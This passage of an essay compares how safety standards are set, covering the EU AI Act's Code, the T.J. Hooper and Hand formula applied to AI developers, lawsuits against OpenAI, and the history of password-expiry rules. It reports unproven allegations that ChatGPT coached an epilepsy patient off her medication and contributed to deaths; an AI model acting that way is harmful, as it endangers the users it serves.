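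The new test may also affect models already on sale. The Code requires a provider to update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. One example the Code gives is a material improvement in evaluation methods. A provider that had relied on the old test to show that its model could not break into networks would probably have to reassess that risk.

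Article 55 asks for "standardised" protocols. The better reading is that a provider must run the test in a fixed, documented way that others can repeat, which the university's published code makes possible. A provider could object that a test from a single university is not standardised, and the text gives this objection some support. But if "standardised" meant that a standards body had to approve every protocol, providers could not have complied so far, since no such standards exist.

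Without a register, the provider would run the old test and keep a written justification, as the Code requires when a provider relies on a particular practice. The AI Office might ask to see it a year later, and the two would then argue in private about whether the provider should have read the paper.

### Uncertainty, value choices and the power of officials

Critics of moving standards complain mainly about that last possibility. The European policy institute interface presents the Code as a way out of the usual dilemma over how detailed rules should be, since broad wording like the Act's leaves companies unsure what compliance involves. But *Global AI Governance Overview* finds the Code itself too vague, because it requires risk tiers and thresholds but gives too little guidance on how to turn them into a working system.

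Under the reasoning in Kalkar, some uncertainty is necessary if protection is to keep up with the danger. That is fair to companies with large research staffs, which probably know the forefront of their field better than any official does. But AI providers bear more of the uncertainty than the reactor's operator did, because they have no licence to rely on. A register would remove much of it if each entry carried a date and applied only to evaluations that began some weeks after that date. The Commission can also take account of honest mistakes, since it may fine a provider only for intentional or negligent breaches.

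Another objection concerns who makes the moral decisions. In the example, the new test finds three more dangerous abilities for an extra €800,000. Engineers can measure both numbers, but whether the findings are worth the money is a moral judgment. A standards committee makes the same kind of judgment when it sets a pass mark, since a strict mark holds back some harmless models and a lenient one lets through some dangerous ones. This choice affects people who have no seat on the committee, while companies often have one. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that industry's part in writing standards, and the discretion the Act leaves to providers, could weaken the limits on AI agents.

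Defenders can answer that every safety rule involves such choices, and that Kalkar allowed bodies other than parliament to make them. But the Court gave the decision about acceptable risk to the executive, which answers to parliament, and a private standards association does not. The present arrangement is a more useful comparison, because each company now first decides for itself how much systemic risk is acceptable. Moving that decision to even an imperfect public body would be an improvement. Splitting the question would help. The Scientific Panel could report how many dangers a test detects and what it costs, and the Commission could decide whether providers must pay for it and publish its reasons.

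The memo's process would meet this objection but raise another, that officials would be setting standards case by case. A harmonised standard goes through drafting committees, public comment and a vote by national standards bodies. Under the memo's process, the AI Office could skip these steps and make a new test effectively compulsory through an entry in a register. Companies could suspect officials of favouring whichever laboratory they know best, and small research groups could suspect them of bias against groups they know less well.

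The main reason to accept this is speed. According to interface, European standards can take years to develop, while the Code took eleven months. Its drafters expected officials to fill gaps. In their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they ask the AI Office to issue continuing guidance on how to comply as new developments arise, and they would allow emergency updates to the Code in very rare cases. Anyone could also submit evidence to the register, which is not always true of standards committees, and a court could still overturn a fine based on a bad entry. Court review would be a weak check, however, if European judges deferred to the Commission on scientific questions as German judges did to their nuclear regulators, and a fair hearing before the AI Office would then matter more.

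After some use, register entries could also serve as drafts for a later standard. The argument from time holds only while a standard is forthcoming. If the Commission never requested one, the stopgap would become the permanent way of making rules, and providers would never get the presumption of conformity that the Act offers them.

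## The T.J. Hooper: when a court requires what an industry does not do

The EU's AI Office can tell a provider in advance that its methods are out of date, but a court hearing a negligence claim usually decides what the defendant should have done only after someone has suffered harm. The court compares the defendant's conduct with the standard of care, which is the caution it expects from a reasonable person in the same position. A company that did what its competitors do will offer this as evidence that it was careful. In most fields American courts treat such evidence as relevant but not conclusive. The best-known statement of that rule comes from The T.J. Hooper, a case about two tugboats.

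### Two tugs without working radios

In March 1928 the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* left Hampton Roads, Virginia, for New York and New England, each towing three barges of coal. They passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered, around midnight on 8 March in fair weather. The next day a gale struck them near Atlantic City, and the last barge in each tow began to leak. The tugs rescued the crews of both barges, which sank on 10 March.

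Four other tugs, also towing three barges each, had set out at about the same time and had taken shelter at the breakwater. Three of their masters testified at the trial, and Coxe (1931) concluded in his judgment, *The T.J. Hooper*, that the four tugs had stopped because of weather forecasts, which the government broadcast by radio twice a day. The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* received no forecasts. Their radios, one of them home-made, were the masters' own and did not work properly. Both masters admitted that the forecasts would probably have made them take shelter too. Coxe thought the weather alone had given them no reason to stop, so the negligence claim depended on whether the tugs' owner had a duty to provide working radios.

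No statute imposed that duty, since the federal radio law did not apply to tugs of this type. Coxe found the duty in common practice. A master testifying for the tugs had said that 90 per cent of coastal tugs carried radios, which Coxe described as almost a universal practice. At trial, the owner lost because it had done less than most of the industry.

The owner appealed and lost again, but for a different reason. In the appeal judgment, *The Tj Hooper*, Hand (1932) found that only one company supplied its tugs with radios, while the others left the matter to their crews. Coxe had counted all tugs that carried a radio, regardless of who provided it. By Hand's count, the owner had done no less than most of its competitors, so the court had to decide whether that was a defence.

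Learned Hand held that following industry custom was not enough. Reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, he wrote, but a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Courts must therefore decide what is required, and some precautions are so important that a defendant isn't excused for omitting them even if everyone else does too. A suitable radio was cheap, reasonably reliable if maintained, and gave warnings that a tug could get in no other way. Tugs towing half a mile of heavy barges were also in more danger from bad weather than other vessels.

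Hand noted that there was "no custom at all" about radios, because some tugs had them and some did not. He added that when some owners had thought a device necessary, the court could at least say they were right. The decision itself therefore covers an industry whose members disagree, and Hand did not need to condemn all of it. His remark about universal neglect went further than the facts, but later courts have adopted it. A federal appeals court cited Hand in 2002 for the point that custom is only some evidence of what is reasonable, because an entire industry may be negligent. Another wrote in 2013 that even formal industry standards do not settle the matter. A third, in 1996, cautioned that judges need a good reason before finding that a whole trade has lagged.

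The evidence that radios worked was unusually good. Similar tugs with similar loads had sailed the same route on the same days, and those with forecasts had taken shelter. Few AI safety practices have comparable evidence. The tugs' owner was liable even though the missing radios were not the only cause of the loss. Both barges were unfit for sea, one overloaded and the other leaking before it left port, so the tugs' owner had to pay the barge owner only half the barges' value.

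### Hand's formula and an AI example

Hand later gave a general method for deciding which precautions a defendant owes. In January 1944 the barge *Anna C*, carrying flour, broke loose in New York Harbor and drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in her hull. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but her attendant had left the previous afternoon and nobody was aboard to notice the leak. As Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, explained, the owner's duty depended on three quantities: the probability *P* that the barge would break loose, the loss *L* if she did, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. The owner is liable for omitting a precaution if

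*B* < *P* × *L*.

Hand did not put numbers into the formula. He held that in a crowded wartime harbour the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours. He left open whether the owner also needed an attendant at night, and suggested that custom might properly decide that.

Suppose a developer could pay outside specialists to test whether a new model can break into computer networks. The tests and the delay to the release would cost $4 million (*B*), and if criminals used the model to shut down hospital computers, the loss would be $1 billion (*L*). All the figures are invented. If the probability of such an attack is 1 in 100 (*P*), then *P* × *L* is $10 million. If testing would lead to safeguards that certainly prevent the attack, the developer has a duty to have the tests done, because $10 million is more than *B*.

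No test is that reliable, however. If the tests would prevent only half of such attacks, the burden should be compared with the harm they would avoid, which is half of *P* × *L*. That is $5 million, still slightly more than the cost. Other values of *P* give different answers:

| Probability of the attack (invented) | Expected harm, *P* × *L* | Harm avoided if tests prevent half of attacks | Does the developer owe a $4 million test? |
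|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | $20 million | $10 million | Yes |
| 1 in 100 | $10 million | $5 million | Yes |
| 1 in 200 | $5 million | $2.5 million | Only if the tests prevent most attacks |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 million | $0.5 million | No |

A developer would have to run a test that prevents half of attacks only if the probability of an attack were above about 1 in 125. Nobody can measure the probability that precisely for an attack that has never happened, using a model that nobody outside the company has used. One competent expert could honestly choose the top row of the table and another the bottom row. The loss is no easier to estimate. If it were $100 billion, the developer would have to run the same test even at a probability of 1 in 12,500.

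The formula works better for precautions that cost little, because a rough estimate of the danger is enough. Hand did not need to know how often gales sink barges to see that a radio was worth buying. A court would find it easier to require an AI developer to keep records of its tests, or to read users' reports of dangerous behaviour, than to require it to delay a release for six months.

A jury should use the probability of harm that a careful developer would have estimated before the release, but it considers the question after the harm has happened, when the harm is likely to seem more predictable than it was. A written estimate from before the release would help the jury avoid this mistake. It could also be the plaintiff's best evidence if the developer had estimated a high risk and gone ahead anyway.

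### Doctors, and a court that overruled them

Medicine is the main exception to Hand's rule. American courts have traditionally judged a doctor by what competent doctors in the same field ordinarily do, and other doctors testify about what that is, so the profession in effect sets its own standard.

The Supreme Court of Washington State departed from this in a case about glaucoma, a disease in which pressure in the eye gradually destroys sight. Barbara Helling had seen her eye doctors repeatedly since 1959, and they had blamed her problems on her contact lenses. When one of them tested her eye pressure in October 1968, she was 32 and had lost nearly all her peripheral vision. Experts for both sides agreed that the profession did not require routine tests for patients under 40, because at most about one in 25,000 of them had the disease.

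Hunter (1974), writing for the majority in *Helling v. Carey*, held that the doctors were still negligent. He quoted Hand's opinion in full on this point, along with a 1903 opinion in which Justice Holmes wrote that what people usually do "may be evidence of what ought to be done" but does not determine it. The pressure test was simple, harmless and fairly cheap, and could detect the disease early enough for doctors to stop it. The court did not leave the question of negligence to a jury, and sent the case back only for a decision on damages.

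Hand's formula gives some support to this result. If a test had cost $10, an invented figure, testing 25,000 young patients would have cost $250,000 and found about one case. Many people would think saving someone's sight worth that much. But this leaves out the cost of further examinations for healthy patients with high readings. The court made no such calculation. Hunter reasoned that the one patient in 25,000 was entitled to the same protection as patients over 40. That is a normative reason, and on its own it would make rarity irrelevant, whereas under Hand's formula a rarer harm counts for less.

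In a concurring opinion, Justice Utter worried about blaming doctors who had taken every precaution their profession prescribed. He thought the court was really imposing something close to strict liability, under which defendants pay for harm even if they took reasonable care. He would have imposed strict liability openly, reasoning that an innocent patient should not bear a loss that such a simple test could have prevented.

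Several other state courts declined to follow *Helling*, and Washington's legislature passed a statute on the standard of care for doctors. But the Washington court held in *Gates v. Jensen* (1979) that reasonable prudence could still require more care than the profession customarily took. Elsewhere, custom has largely kept its special position in medicine.

One reason for courts to defer to custom is that judges and jurors understand little about eye disease or the training of AI models, and a precaution that looks obvious to them may have drawbacks that only practitioners know about. Utter himself thought that jurors found few subjects harder than medical standards. Custom is also more predictable, since a doctor can find out what other doctors do but not what a court will decide ten years later. The argument against deference is that an industry can be slow to adopt a precaution because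 its members copy one another, or because a firm that pays for the precaution loses business to one that does not. The people who would benefit from the precaution may also have no say in what becomes customary.

These reasons for deference are weaker in AI than in medicine. Developers have expertise, but they get little feedback on how well they prevent rare disasters, while eye doctors regularly see patients who have lost their sight. Custom is also a less predictable standard when practice varies so much. Gupta (2024), in *Industry AI “Standards” May Be a Good Band-Aid*, gives the example of model cards, documents that describe a model's training and safety measures. Meta disclosed the training data in the card for its first LLaMA model but not in the card for the second. Many AI practices, like radios in 1928, are used by some companies and not by others.

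Even so, *Helling* would not do much to justify requiring dangerous-capability tests. Utter listed the conditions that justified overriding the profession: a simple, well-known and harmless test, definitive results, and a disease that doctors could stop if they found it early but could not reverse later. A catastrophe would be irreversible, but a low score on a capability test is far from definitive, and experts do not agree on which safeguards are adequate when a model scores high.

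In his 2024 article *AI Malpractice*, the American law professor Bryan Choi considered whether the law should treat AI developers like doctors. He argued for strict liability in the near term, partly because society does not yet depend on AI as it depends on medicine. Once there are customs worth deferring to, he would have courts apply a customary standard where experts disagree and ordinary reasonable care where they have agreed on a baseline. Strict liability would make developers pay for harm, but it would not specify which precautions to take.

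### Industry practice in suits against AI developers

The clearest ruling so far on an AI developer's care came in the defamation case *Walters v. OpenAI*. A journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely stated that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued in Georgia. According to the ABA Journal, he argued that a prudent person would not release a system that makes up false statements about people. In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

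On negligence, Cason relied heavily on comparing OpenAI with the industry. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that the standard in defamation law is what a reasonable publisher with the skill and experience typical of the profession would do. Walters offered no evidence of what such a publisher would have done, while OpenAI's expert testified, without contradiction, that the company led the industry in reducing false output. Cason found that OpenAI had taken reasonable care because of these "industry-leading efforts" (quoted in Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*) and because it had repeatedly warned users about errors. She added that holding a developer liable merely because it knew its system could make mistakes would be strict liability.

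In *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand would not let an owner rely on what other owners did. A developer that leads its industry has a better argument than one that only keeps up, but it can also fall short if the whole industry lags. Goldman points out in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that OpenAI is so large that it essentially sets the standard this ruling holds it to, while smaller companies may struggle to match it. Walters could have argued that the whole industry should have done more, but he would have needed an expert to name a precaution that was available and worth its cost.

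The ruling has limited reach because it comes from a trial court, it concerns publishers, and Cason gave two other reasons that would each have defeated the claim. The first was that the journalist had not believed the statement, so it could not have defamed Walters. The second was that Walters could not recover any damages.

Suits over deaths and psychological harm could produce a broader ruling. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count thirteen more complaints on 13 and 14 October alone, eight of them from state attorneys general. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, but they also allege that it released one model after another without enough testing. Iowa has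 a separate claim about how OpenAI tested autonomous agents.

Plaintiffs in the private suits use several different standards to show what OpenAI should have done:

- Other products: the family of Zane Shamblin, who died at 23, points to safer alternatives that OpenAI could have used. According to McGuireWoods (2025), these include ending conversations about self-harm and adopting effective guardrails "deployed elsewhere".
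- Testing before release: in Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), Jacob Irwin alleges that OpenAI deliberately cut safety testing short in order to release ChatGPT sooner.
- Criminal law: four of the eight cases in the original request for coordination rely on "negligence per se", in which breaking a law counts as carelessness. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that all four cite California's law against aiding suicide.
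- The company's own rules: the parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy and died after allegedly following ChatGPT's plan for stopping her medication, cite OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rulebook for how models should behave.

Shamblin's family has the argument closest to *The T.J. Hooper*. If other companies already use a safeguard, a court can infer that it is feasible, and OpenAI can hardly claim that nobody thought it necessary. The family would still have to show that the safeguard would probably have prevented the death. In *The T.J. Hooper*, the masters of the *Hooper* and the *Montrose* provided that evidence by admitting what they would have done with a forecast. Shamblin cannot testify about how a different chatbot would have changed what happened. The plaintiffs who rely on criminal law do not need to prove any industry custom, but they must prove that the law applies to what a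 chatbot wrote.

No court appears to have decided yet, in an injury suit against an AI developer, whether following industry practice is enough. The rulings so far concern preliminary matters. In 2025 a federal court in Florida let design claims against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, go ahead, but the case settled before the court reached the merits (Mondaq, *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*). In April 2026 a federal judge let a family's suit against OpenAI continue alongside a related one in state court (Legal Newsline, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). OpenAI also disputes that product liability law applies to it, arguing in suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). In late November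 it was still asking the court to dismiss those suits (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

### Laws that protect firms for following a framework

A legislature can reduce the uncertainty by stating in advance what counts as enough care. Ohio's 2018 Data Protection Act gives a company a defence to negligence claims over a data breach if its written security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework. When the publisher revises the framework, the company has a year to conform to the new version. Texas's 2025 AI law has a narrower defence, for a company that finds its own violation through internal review and substantially complies with a recognised framework for managing AI risks. That defence covers breaches of the Texas law, which only the state's Attorney General can enforce, but not an injured person's negligence suit.

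Such laws reward companies for adopting precautions before anything goes wrong, and they offer the predictability that Hand's rule lacks. But they also prevent a court from finding that the framework lagged. If tug owners had written a framework in 1928 that left radios to the crew, a law like Ohio's could have protected the owner of the *Hooper*. The case for protection is therefore stronger when people outside the industry write the framework and revise it often, and when it is specific enough for a court to tell whether a company followed it. A weaker form of protection would presume that a company following the framework had been careful, but let an injured person show that the framework omitted a cheap and effective precaution. California's SB 813 would raise the same issue if courts treated a successful audit as proof of care.

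Some advocates want lawmakers to impose the duty as well. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) calls for a legal duty of care for chatbot companies in place of voluntary commitments. Such a duty would establish that the companies owe their users care, but unless the law specified how much care was enough, courts would still have to decide.

### How publishing a practice affects liability

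Publishing a best practice can create liability for companies that ignore it, even if the publisher calls it voluntary. Once the Frontier Model Forum has recommended a way of testing models, a developer can't easily claim that it didn't know of the method or that nobody thought it feasible. A plaintiff's expert can show the document to a jury and ask why the developer did less. One careful company can create the same risk for its rivals by describing what it does, since Hand gave weight to the judgement of the few owners who had thought radios necessary.

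A company's publications can also be used against it. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that Wan's parents point to a difference within the Model Spec. It treats refusing to reproduce copyrighted text as a firm rule that users can't override, but gives its guidance on medical advice lower authority. They argue that OpenAI therefore "knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed". This argument would have been harder to make if OpenAI hadn't published the rulebook. The allegations are unproven, and OpenAI says that Wan used a model it has since discontinued. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against companies that mislead consumers, which gives lawyers another reason to be cautious about public promises.

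Companies may respond by publishing less, or in vaguer terms. Other developers would then learn less from them, and regulators would have less to build standards on. The suits are too recent to show whether this is happening, and companies also have reasons to keep publishing. OpenAI won on negligence in *Walters* partly because it could point to its efforts and its warnings. Staying silent also gives limited protection, since plaintiffs can usually obtain a company's internal documents during a lawsuit. A company ahead of its rivals might welcome a published practice that makes them spend more.

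California's SB 53 removes part of the choice by requiring large developers to publish their safety frameworks. American evidence law addresses a similar problem by generally barring plaintiffs from using a repair made after an accident to prove that the defendant was careless before it. Part of the reason is that companies might otherwise be afraid to make repairs. Extending that protection to every published safety practice would go too far, because it would keep from juries the best evidence that a precaution was known and affordable. A narrower rule could let plaintiffs use a published practice to prove those two facts but still require them to show that the precaution was worth its cost in their case.

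## Two password rules: one withdrawn, one made law

When courts, auditors or regulators hold firms to a published practice, any mistake in the practice becomes compulsory too. For example, organisations spent decades making people change their passwords every few months because experts considered it best practice. Researchers then found that it achieved little, and the American government's standards body first discouraged it and later prohibited it. By contrast, the British government advised manufacturers in 2018 not to give every device the same password, and made that advice law in 2024.

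### Why organisations made people change their passwords

Password expiry makes users choose a new password at fixed intervals. It was meant to change the password before an attacker could finish guessing it, and to lock out any intruder who already had it at the next change.

*Security Myths and Passwords* (2006) traces the first justification for monthly password changes to a time when mainframe computers had no network connections, password cracking was the main worry, and attackers had little computing power. In it, Gene Spafford of Purdue University warned that rules of thumb stay in security policies after their unstated assumptions have stopped being true. In another post for CERIAS, Purdue's security research centre, he called "folklore and superstition accepted as best practice" rampant in his field.

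Official guidance lent authority to password expiry. In April 1985 the Department of Defense issued a password guideline for systems that handled classified and other sensitive information, which it described as "a set of good practices". In May the National Bureau of Standards issued a federal standard, *Password Usage*, which covered how long a password should last. Branstad and Gallegos, in *Auditing Password Usage*, advised auditors to check whether organisations conformed to that standard.

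Auditors then spread the practice to ordinary companies. According to Transvasive's *Why Password Rotation is Bad* (2010), financial auditors required regular password changes because this was a generally accepted "best practice", and the payment card industry's security standard required a change at least every 90 days. Employees often complained about the rule but rarely questioned whether it improved security. Auditors had little reason to question it either, since checking that a system forces password changes is much easier than finding out whether the changes keep intruders out.

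Once an organisation had adopted the rule, people could treat its adoption as evidence that the rule was good. Slashdot's *Frequent password changes are the enemy of security, FTC technologist says* reports that Lorrie Cranor, then chief technologist at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), asked colleagues about the agency's advice to change passwords often. They replied that it must be good advice because the FTC changed its own passwords every 60 days.

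### How much a change can gain against guessing

Suppose an attacker can make *R* guesses a day, a password lasts *L* days, and there are *S* equally likely passwords. The attacker's chance of finding the password before it expires is *L* × *R* / *S*, up to a maximum of 1. An expiry rule that halves the lifetime halves the chance of finding each password, but the attacker can start again on the next one, and monthly changes give twelve chances a year instead of one.

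Sonia Chiasson and Paul van Oorschot calculated in 2015 how much of the benefit remains. Let *c* be the share of all possible passwords that the attacker can try in a year. If the password never changes, the attacker works through the list without repeating a guess and succeeds with probability *c*. If the user picks a new random password in each of *n* equal periods, the attacker can try only *c*/*n* of the list in each, and the chance of at least one success during the year is

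1 − (1 − *c*/*n*)^*n*.

The table applies this formula to four attackers of different speeds.

| Share of all passwords the attacker can try in a year | Chance of success with no changes | With a change every three months | With a change every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.996% | 0.995% |
| 50% | 50% | 41% | 39% |
| 100% | 100% | 68% | 63% |
| 400% (the whole list every three months) | 100% | 100% | 98% |

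Expiry helps most against an attacker who would need the full year to try every password on the list. Even then, changing the password every day lowers the attacker's chance of success only from 100 to 63 per cent. Adding one random lower-case letter to a password that is never changed would make the list 26 times as long and lower the chance to about 4 per cent. Chiasson and van Oorschot concluded that even the best possible benefit of expiry is relatively minor. Their calculation also favours expiry, because it assumes that every new password is random.

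### The study of expired university accounts

The second justification, that a new password locks out an intruder who has the old one, also depends on how people choose the new one. *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (Zhang, Monrose and Reiter, 2010) reported the first large-scale test of this justification. The University of North Carolina required a new password every three months, and the researchers obtained 51,141 passwords, in scrambled form, from 10,374 of its defunct accounts. Each account had between four and 15 passwords, in the order the user had chosen them.

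The researchers recovered 31,075 of the passwords with standard cracking tools and their own methods. In 7,752 accounts, they had at least one password that the user had later replaced. For each of these accounts, they took a known password and tried to derive a later one from it, as an intruder would after a forced change.

Their program applied small alterations, such as raising a digit by one (changing "tar!heel1" to "tar!heel2"), repeating an exclamation mark or moving a block of characters. It had 534 alterations and could combine up to three. It learned which alterations to try first from four fifths of the accounts, and the researchers tested it on the remaining fifth, rotating the groups. The most successful single alteration replaced a 1 with a 2.

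On average, the program found the later password in 41 per cent of accounts, in under three seconds each. This speed requires unlimited guesses, for example against stolen files encrypted with the new password. Locking an account after a few wrong attempts gives better protection, but a simpler version of the program still broke 13 per cent of accounts within five guesses and 18 per cent within ten. With unlimited guesses, the program's success rate rose to 63 per cent for users who had previously altered an old password in one of these ways.

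Stronger passwords did not consistently give more protection. When Zhang and colleagues ranked accounts by estimated password strength, the program broke 54 per cent of the weakest fifth and 22 per cent of the next, but at least 40 per cent of each of the three strongest fifths. They suggest that people who have worked hard to think of one good password may be unwilling to do it again, though they did not test this.

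The 41 per cent figure covers only accounts for which the researchers had already cracked a password, and those accounts probably had weaker passwords than the rest. If the program could have broken none of the excluded accounts, the overall figure would be about 31 per cent. But the list of alterations was incomplete, so a better program might have broken more.

The results also show that expiry had some effect. The program failed in 59 per cent of accounts, where a forced change would have locked out an intruder who relied on this method alone. But when passwords change every three months, an intruder who steals one at a random time has an average of six or seven weeks to use it. LOPSA's *In defense of password expiration* conceded in 2006 that expiry does nothing against an attacker who wants to do all the damage at once. It now carries a note from its author, who no longer considers expiry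 useful.

Zhang and colleagues did not measure break-ins. They had no comparable university without password expiry, so they could not test whether the rule reduced break-ins or led people to choose weaker passwords. They recommended considering abolishing expiry because its benefit was weak and partial, and it was known to annoy users. They suggested asking users to choose a much longer password in exchange for being allowed to keep it.

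### From "should not" to "shall not"

The National Bureau of Standards later became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to *NIST's New Password Rule Book*, published by ISACA, an association of IT auditors, NIST's earlier guidelines had also advocated regular password resets. In June 2017 NIST reversed its position: "Verifiers SHOULD NOT require memorized secrets to be changed arbitrarily (e.g., periodically)." Verifiers are the systems that check passwords, which NIST calls "memorized secrets".

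NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) replaced this advice with a prohibition: "Verifiers and CSPs SHALL NOT require subscribers to change passwords periodically." CSPs, or credential service providers, issue and manage login credentials. NIST defines "SHOULD NOT" as discouraging a course of action without prohibiting it, and "SHALL NOT" as permitting no deviation by anyone who claims to conform to the document. Federal agencies generally have to conform, but a private company may ignore both versions unless a contract or another rule requires it to comply.

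Under either version, a verifier must still force a password change if there is evidence of compromise. NIST explained in its FAQ that periodic changes give a false sense of security, because attackers can apply the same common alterations that users make. It added that people have less reason to choose a strong password if they expect to keep it only briefly.

The label "best practice" moved to the new advice soon after the official guidance changed. Schneier's *Changes in Password Best Practices* (2017) told readers not to make people change passwords without a sign of compromise, and called expiry "an old idea for an old way we used computers". EDUCAUSE Review's *NIST Has Spoken* (2017) welcomed the change, and said that researchers and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre were among those who had opposed the old password rules for years. But NIST advised against expiry only seven years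 after the study of university accounts, and prohibited it 15 years after the study.

Rules and habits based on the old guidance have outlasted it. *Clarify recommendations about password expiration* (Hickford, 2024), a comment on NIST's draft, reports that many security professionals Hickford had worked with still thought NIST recommended expiry. The payment card industry has only softened its rule. Version 4.0 of its standard, published in 2022, requires a business that relies on passwords alone for a user's access either to have them changed at least every 90 days or to continuously analyse the security of the accounts. A federal agency that takes card payments can comply with both this standard and NIST's prohibition, most simply by requiring a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone.

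### How Britain made three guidelines compulsory

A universal default password is one that a manufacturer gives to every unit of a product. Anyone who reads it in one camera's manual can log in to every camera of that model whose owner has not changed it. In 2016, malicious software called Mirai spread to hundreds of thousands of cameras, video recorders and routers by trying about 60 factory username and password combinations. Criminals used these devices to knock well-known websites offline.

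The UK's *Code of Practice for Consumer IoT Security*, published in October 2018, listed "No default passwords" first among its thirteen guidelines for internet-connected devices. Others included encrypting communications and making devices resilient to power cuts. Bellman and van Oorschot call the password guideline a specific outcome because it implies what a manufacturer should do. They contrast it with another of the thirteen, "Validate input data", which leaves that open.

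ETSI, a European standards body, turned the thirteen guidelines into a technical standard with several provisions under each. This detail matters for passwords, because a manufacturer could obey a ban on universal passwords by numbering them "password1", "password2" and so on, which an attacker would soon work out. As Barrera and colleagues note, the ETSI standard therefore requires a method of generating passwords that reduces the risk of automated attack, and it gives this numbering as an example of what to avoid. It also warns against basing a password on information the device broadcasts, such as the name of its wireless network.

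The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 gave ministers the power to set security requirements for such devices. The first requirements took effect on 29 April 2024 and cover only three of the thirteen guidelines.

| Guideline of 2018 | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| No default passwords | Each device has its own password, or the user sets one; the manufacturer may not use an easily guessed sequence |
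| Implement a vulnerability disclosure policy | The manufacturer publishes a contact for people who find security flaws, and says when they can expect a reply and progress reports |
| Keep software updated | The manufacturer publishes the minimum period for which the device will receive security updates |

The government chose these three mainly because it expected them to bring the largest security benefits in the short term. Its 2018 code put them at the top of the list for that reason, and its 2019 consultation proposed legislation based on the same "top three". They also make sense for almost any connected product. For example, neither a doorbell nor a baby monitor should share its password with every other unit, even though the two need different protection against power cuts.

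The law requires less than the guidelines do, especially on updates. Under the guidelines, manufacturers should keep software updated, while the law requires them only to publish how long they will do so. A manufacturer could therefore promise a very short period, as long as it told customers. Buyers can compare these promises, and a regulator can check whether the manufacturer published one without having to decide how long each type of product should receive updates.

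A manufacturer that meets the corresponding provisions of the ETSI standard also counts as complying with the law. The other ten guidelines, including those on secure communication and safe password storage, remain voluntary in Britain. Some of these may matter more to a device's security than a published contact address. The government left them out of the law based on a judgement about which duties it could define and enforce for thousands of different products.

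A manufacturer that breaks the rules can be fined up to £10 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The rules' effect on attacks is hard to measure because attackers can use devices anywhere, and most of the world's connected devices were never sold in Britain.

### Why lists of required measures grow

Cormac Herley, a Microsoft researcher and one of the critics whom EDUCAUSE Review names, offered a general explanation for why rules like password expiry last so long. His *Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016) starts from the premise that one break-in proves a system insecure, but no observation proves it secure, because an attacker may find a way in tomorrow or may already have done so unnoticed.

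Nobody can therefore refute a claim that a measure is necessary for security. Suppose an expert claims that a company is insecure unless its staff change their passwords every 90 days. To disprove this, a critic would have to find a secure company that never requires changes. The critic might find one with no known intrusion in ten years, but the expert can reply that the company was lucky or didn't notice the intruders.

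One successful attack, however, refutes a claim that existing measures are sufficient. New attacks therefore give organisations reasons to add measures, but no observation can prove that an old measure is unnecessary. Herley concluded that lists of measures can only grow, that mistakes accumulate on them, and that people who rely on such claims have no systematic way to decide which measures matter most.

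The best reply is that a rule-maker can ask whether a measure reduces break-ins by enough to justify its burden, without knowing whether the measure is necessary in this absolute sense. Evidence can count against the claim that it does. Zhang and colleagues tested whether expiry made stolen passwords useless, as intended, and found that it often failed to. They did not have to prove that any account was secure without expiry for this finding to count against the requirement, which NIST then withdrew.

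This reply works only if the rule has a stated purpose. Bellman and van Oorschot criticize descriptions of best practices for often omitting the outcome the practice is meant to achieve. When a policy requires password changes only "to improve security", its defenders can answer a test of one purpose by suggesting another. If the policy instead says that changes lock out intruders who have stolen a password, researchers can measure how often that happens.

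The repeal didn't make NIST's list of password rules much shorter either. NIST required passwords of at least eight characters in 2017 and now requires 15 where the password is the only protection. Both versions of its guidelines also require verifiers to reject passwords on a list of common or compromised ones. These rules are better justified than expiry was, since length greatly increases the number of guesses an attacker needs. But organisations replaced old duties with new ones, which is easier for a security department to accept than doing less. Removing a rule is also risky for an official, who may be blamed for the next break-in but won't be personally blamed for the hours that users waste if the rule stays.

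### Comparing the two rules

| | Making users change passwords | Banning universal default passwords |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The first large test came 25 years after the federal guidance and was unfavourable | A major attack had exploited default passwords before Britain wrote the rule |
| Cost | Falls on every user, several times a year | Falls mostly on manufacturers, when they design a product |
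| Checking | An auditor looks at one setting | An inspector buys two devices and compares them |
| Repeal | Slow, because auditors and industries had copied the rule | Ministers can change the regulations, and an obsolete ban would cost little |

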